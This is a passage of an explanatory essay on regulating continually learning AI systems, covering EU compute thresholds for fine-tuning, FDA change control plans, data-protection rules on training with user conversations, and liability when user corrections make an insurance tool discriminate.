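A common estimate of the computation needed for training is 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens. Suppose the insurer trains on 3,000 corrections of 1,000 tokens each, using a model with 70 billion weights. One pass takes about

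6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁸ operations

A third of 10²⁵ is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, so the insurer would need to train more than two million such adapters to reach the higher threshold.

Critics object that computing power is a poor measure of how much a model has changed. Afdideh and colleagues cite Hacker and Holweg's argument that the threshold may miss techniques that use little computing power, such as editing individual facts in a model or steering its internal activity. Experiments by Betley and colleagues support the general point, since a small amount of narrow training changed GPT-4o's behaviour on unrelated subjects.

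An advantage of the threshold is that a company can calculate its computing use before it starts. A rule based on changes in behaviour would require regulators to agree on which behaviours to test, and small firms would have to run the tests to learn whether it applied to them. The threshold also does not determine whether a change to a high-risk system is a substantial modification. If an adapter trained with little computing made a recruitment tool discriminate, the tool could need a new assessment even though the adapter did not make the retailer a provider of the underlying model.

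In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, Wilf-Townsend (2025) warns that if every user's copy of a model learns separately, there may be at least as many different models as users. A threshold based on the original training would then become less and less useful for judging what each copy could do.

### The FDA's change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows makers of AI medical devices to seek approval for future changes along with the device. Congress explicitly authorized this in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI devices two years later. Makers submit the changes in a predetermined change control plan, which has three parts. The last column shows what the insurer might write if it used the same format.

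| Part | What the maker describes | The insurer's equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, whether it happens automatically or manually, and whether it affects every device or only some | A monthly adapter trained on handlers' corrections and used by everyone |
| Modification protocol | How the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update | The allow-list, test margins, approvals and canary |
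| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and how the protocol controls the risks | Clearer letters, but a risk of discouraging valid claims |

Suppose a company makes software that looks for signs of stroke on brain scans. Its plan might allow it to retrain the model on images from new scanners, provided the new version still detects at least 95 per cent of strokes in a specified test. If a version passed, the company could release it without a new submission. It could not use the plan to release a version that detected 93 per cent, or to start diagnosing brain tumours. Changing the plan itself would usually require a new submission too.

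The protocol is a natural place to list the people who may trigger learning, although the three-part format does not call for such a list. The stroke company could state that only scans labelled by two radiologists may enter the training set, and that a hospital administrator's feedback may not. It could also state who may start a training run and who must approve the result. The FDA could then assess the sources of learning before authorising the device.

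Besides such a list, the plan would need limits on the model's performance, because two qualified radiologists can make the same mistake and a role that was suitable when the maker wrote the plan may change later. If each hospital's copy learned from that hospital's staff, the maker would also have to test each copy separately, because an update that worked in one hospital might fail in another.

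The public may not see enough detail to judge how well these controls work. Afdideh and colleagues cite audits that found both older and current FDA submissions left out technical details people would need to evaluate a model's reliability and how it changes. A list of roles would have the same weakness if only the maker and the FDA could read it.

Banking supervisors ask banks to review their models internally. In 2011, the US guidance SR 11-7 called for "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people with enough expertise, independence and influence to get a model changed. The Bank of England's model-risk principles, which took effect for certain banks in May 2024, also call for independent validation. These rules address the people who build, approve and use models. An organisation whose model learns from its staff would have to add rules about whose corrections may train it.

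### Learning from people's conversations

The AI Act largely leaves the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in place, as the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The UK has its own version. Both versions apply when a company learns from identifiable people, even if its AI system is not high-risk.

A customer tells an insurer's AI assistant about a burst pipe to get a claim paid. Using that conversation to train the assistant to serve other customers is a different purpose, so the insurer has to explain it and show that the law permits it. The UK's data-protection regulator also treats developing a model and using it as separate purposes. A customer who read a sentence about "improving our services" in the privacy notice would learn very little about what might happen to the conversation.

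The insurer could ask customers for consent, but they must be free to refuse without losing the service. Handlers' consent is harder to rely on because employees may feel unable to refuse their employer. Their consent also would not cover the claimants mentioned in their letters.

The insurer might also rely on the ground of legitimate interests. It would have to identify a lawful interest, show that it needs the personal data to pursue it, and weigh that interest against the rights of the people concerned. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, accepted that this ground can sometimes support AI training. The outcome depends partly on what people reasonably expect. In May 2025 a German appeal court refused to stop Meta from training on public posts by adults. A claimant writing privately about a flooded bedroom has better reason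 than someone posting publicly to expect that their words won't be used for training.

**Sensitive data.** Health data needs an additional legal condition, such as explicit consent. Another condition allows organisations to process sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and the Omnibus extended it to deployers and to providers of systems that are not high-risk. The bias condition could support a separate fairness audit of how an assistant treats disabled claimants in the EU, but it would not allow the insurer to put their diagnoses into the monthly adapter just to make the assistant's letters sound more natural.

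Where a website or app relies on consent, the GDPR requires a parent's permission for children under 16, though countries can set the age as low as 13, as the UK has. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission amended its rules on children under 13 in 2025. It explained that giving a child's data to another company to train AI is not normally integral to an online service, so it needs separate parental consent. For example, a parent who lets a child use a homework assistant has not agreed to that disclosure.

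**Erasure.** People can ask a company to delete their data in certain circumstances, but deleting a stored conversation does not remove what a model has learned from it. The European Data Protection Board says that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. Whether it is depends on how likely it is that someone could extract the data or obtain it by questioning the model. If a company developed a model unlawfully, regulators can order it to erase the training data or even the model.

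US regulators have already used similar powers. In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers agreed to destroy algorithms built with data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without proper parental consent. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million after the FTC and the Justice Department accused it of keeping children's Alexa recordings for too long and failing to honour parents' deletion requests. In 2025 Italy's regulator fined the maker of the companion chatbot Replika €5 million for failures that included processing data without a valid legal basis and not checking users' ages, and opened a separate inquiry into how the company trained its model. If the insurer were ordered to destroy algorithms built with certain data, its record of which corrections went into each adapter would help it comply without destroying adapters that never used that data.

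Some newer rules directly address training on what users type:

- **China:** National rules from 2023 require providers of generative AI to protect users' inputs and avoid collecting unnecessary personal information. Technical requirements issued in February 2024 tell providers to let users refuse training on their inputs, and suggest that the setting be no more than four clicks from the main screen. Draft rules for human-like companions, published in December 2025, went further and proposed separate consent before training on users' interactions.
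- **California:** Since January 2026, developers of generative AI offered to the public have had to publish a summary of their training data, including whether collection is continuing. The duty applies again when retraining or fine-tuning materially changes the system.
- **United Kingdom:** General data-protection law applies instead of a special rule for chatbots.

An opt-out setting would not settle every case at the insurer. If a customer refuses training but the handler who answers allows it, the conversation contains material from both. The insurer should exclude the whole conversation unless it can reliably remove the customer's part.

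### Who is responsible when ordinary use causes discrimination

In Wilf-Townsend's main example, a developer builds a compliant general model, with effective precautions against racial discrimination. A software company then retrains the model for the insurance industry. The resulting tool keeps learning, and an insurance agent who is only trying to work unintentionally teaches it to discriminate against clients.

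The argument for making the agent liable is that the agent's actions caused the change, and that liability would encourage users to take care. This argument is much stronger when someone deliberately trains a tool to break the law. An agent who only corrected some letters may be unable to test how those corrections changed the tool. Wilf-Townsend also warns that liability may not deter even deliberate offenders if they are hard to find or too poor to pay damages.

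The developer knows far more about training and testing than its customers do. It may have chosen to let users alter the model permanently, and it may be able to restrict their changes. But it cannot foresee every local use, and continual learning shifts some of the developer's control to people with less expertise. If the developer were liable for everything its customers taught the model, it might prevent useful learning or monitor their work closely. Wilf-Townsend notes that such monitoring would create privacy problems.

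The intermediary knows the industry and decides how to adapt the general model to it. It could test the adapted model for discrimination in insurance before release, and it could limit which agents' corrections affect other people. But it may have little control if the developer changes the base model without notice or the agent runs a separate copy that the intermediary cannot inspect.

Existing law divides some of this responsibility. An injured client would often have a claim against the insurance business, regardless of its contract with its software supplier. British equality law, for example, generally makes employers liable for discrimination by staff in the course of their work, unless the employer took all reasonable steps to prevent it. Software suppliers can also face claims. In 2024 a US judge allowed a job applicant to pursue a discrimination case against the recruitment software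 company Workday on the theory that it had acted as an agent of the employers using its tools. The judge did not decide whether the software discriminated.

New EU product-liability rules will cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts deciding whether a product is defective will have to consider the effect of its ability to keep learning. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control will also be treated as its manufacturer. The rules cover harm such as injury and property damage but not discrimination on its own, so Wilf-Townsend's client would have to rely on other law.

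A record of adaptation authority could show whether the agent had permission to change the shared tool, and whether they followed the rules or tried to get round them. For the intermediary, it could show who let one agent's corrections reach every client and which tests were run beforehand. For the developer, it could show which version of the base model the intermediary received, what limits on learning came with it, and whether the developer later changed either. The agent's employer would need the same record to argue that it had taken reasonable steps.

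A company that lets ordinary corrections affect other people should usually carry more responsibility than the person who made the corrections, because the company can set the permissions, test the result and stop a release. In Wilf-Townsend's example, that company would usually be the intermediary, but it would be the insurer if the insurer ran its own training, as in the invented case. The developer should remain responsible for faults in the base model and for any promises it made about the safety of later learning.

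The record would not always show which correction caused the discrimination, particularly if many handlers had contributed. A court could then learn more by asking why the insurer released the adapter without checking it for discrimination than by searching for one handler to blame.
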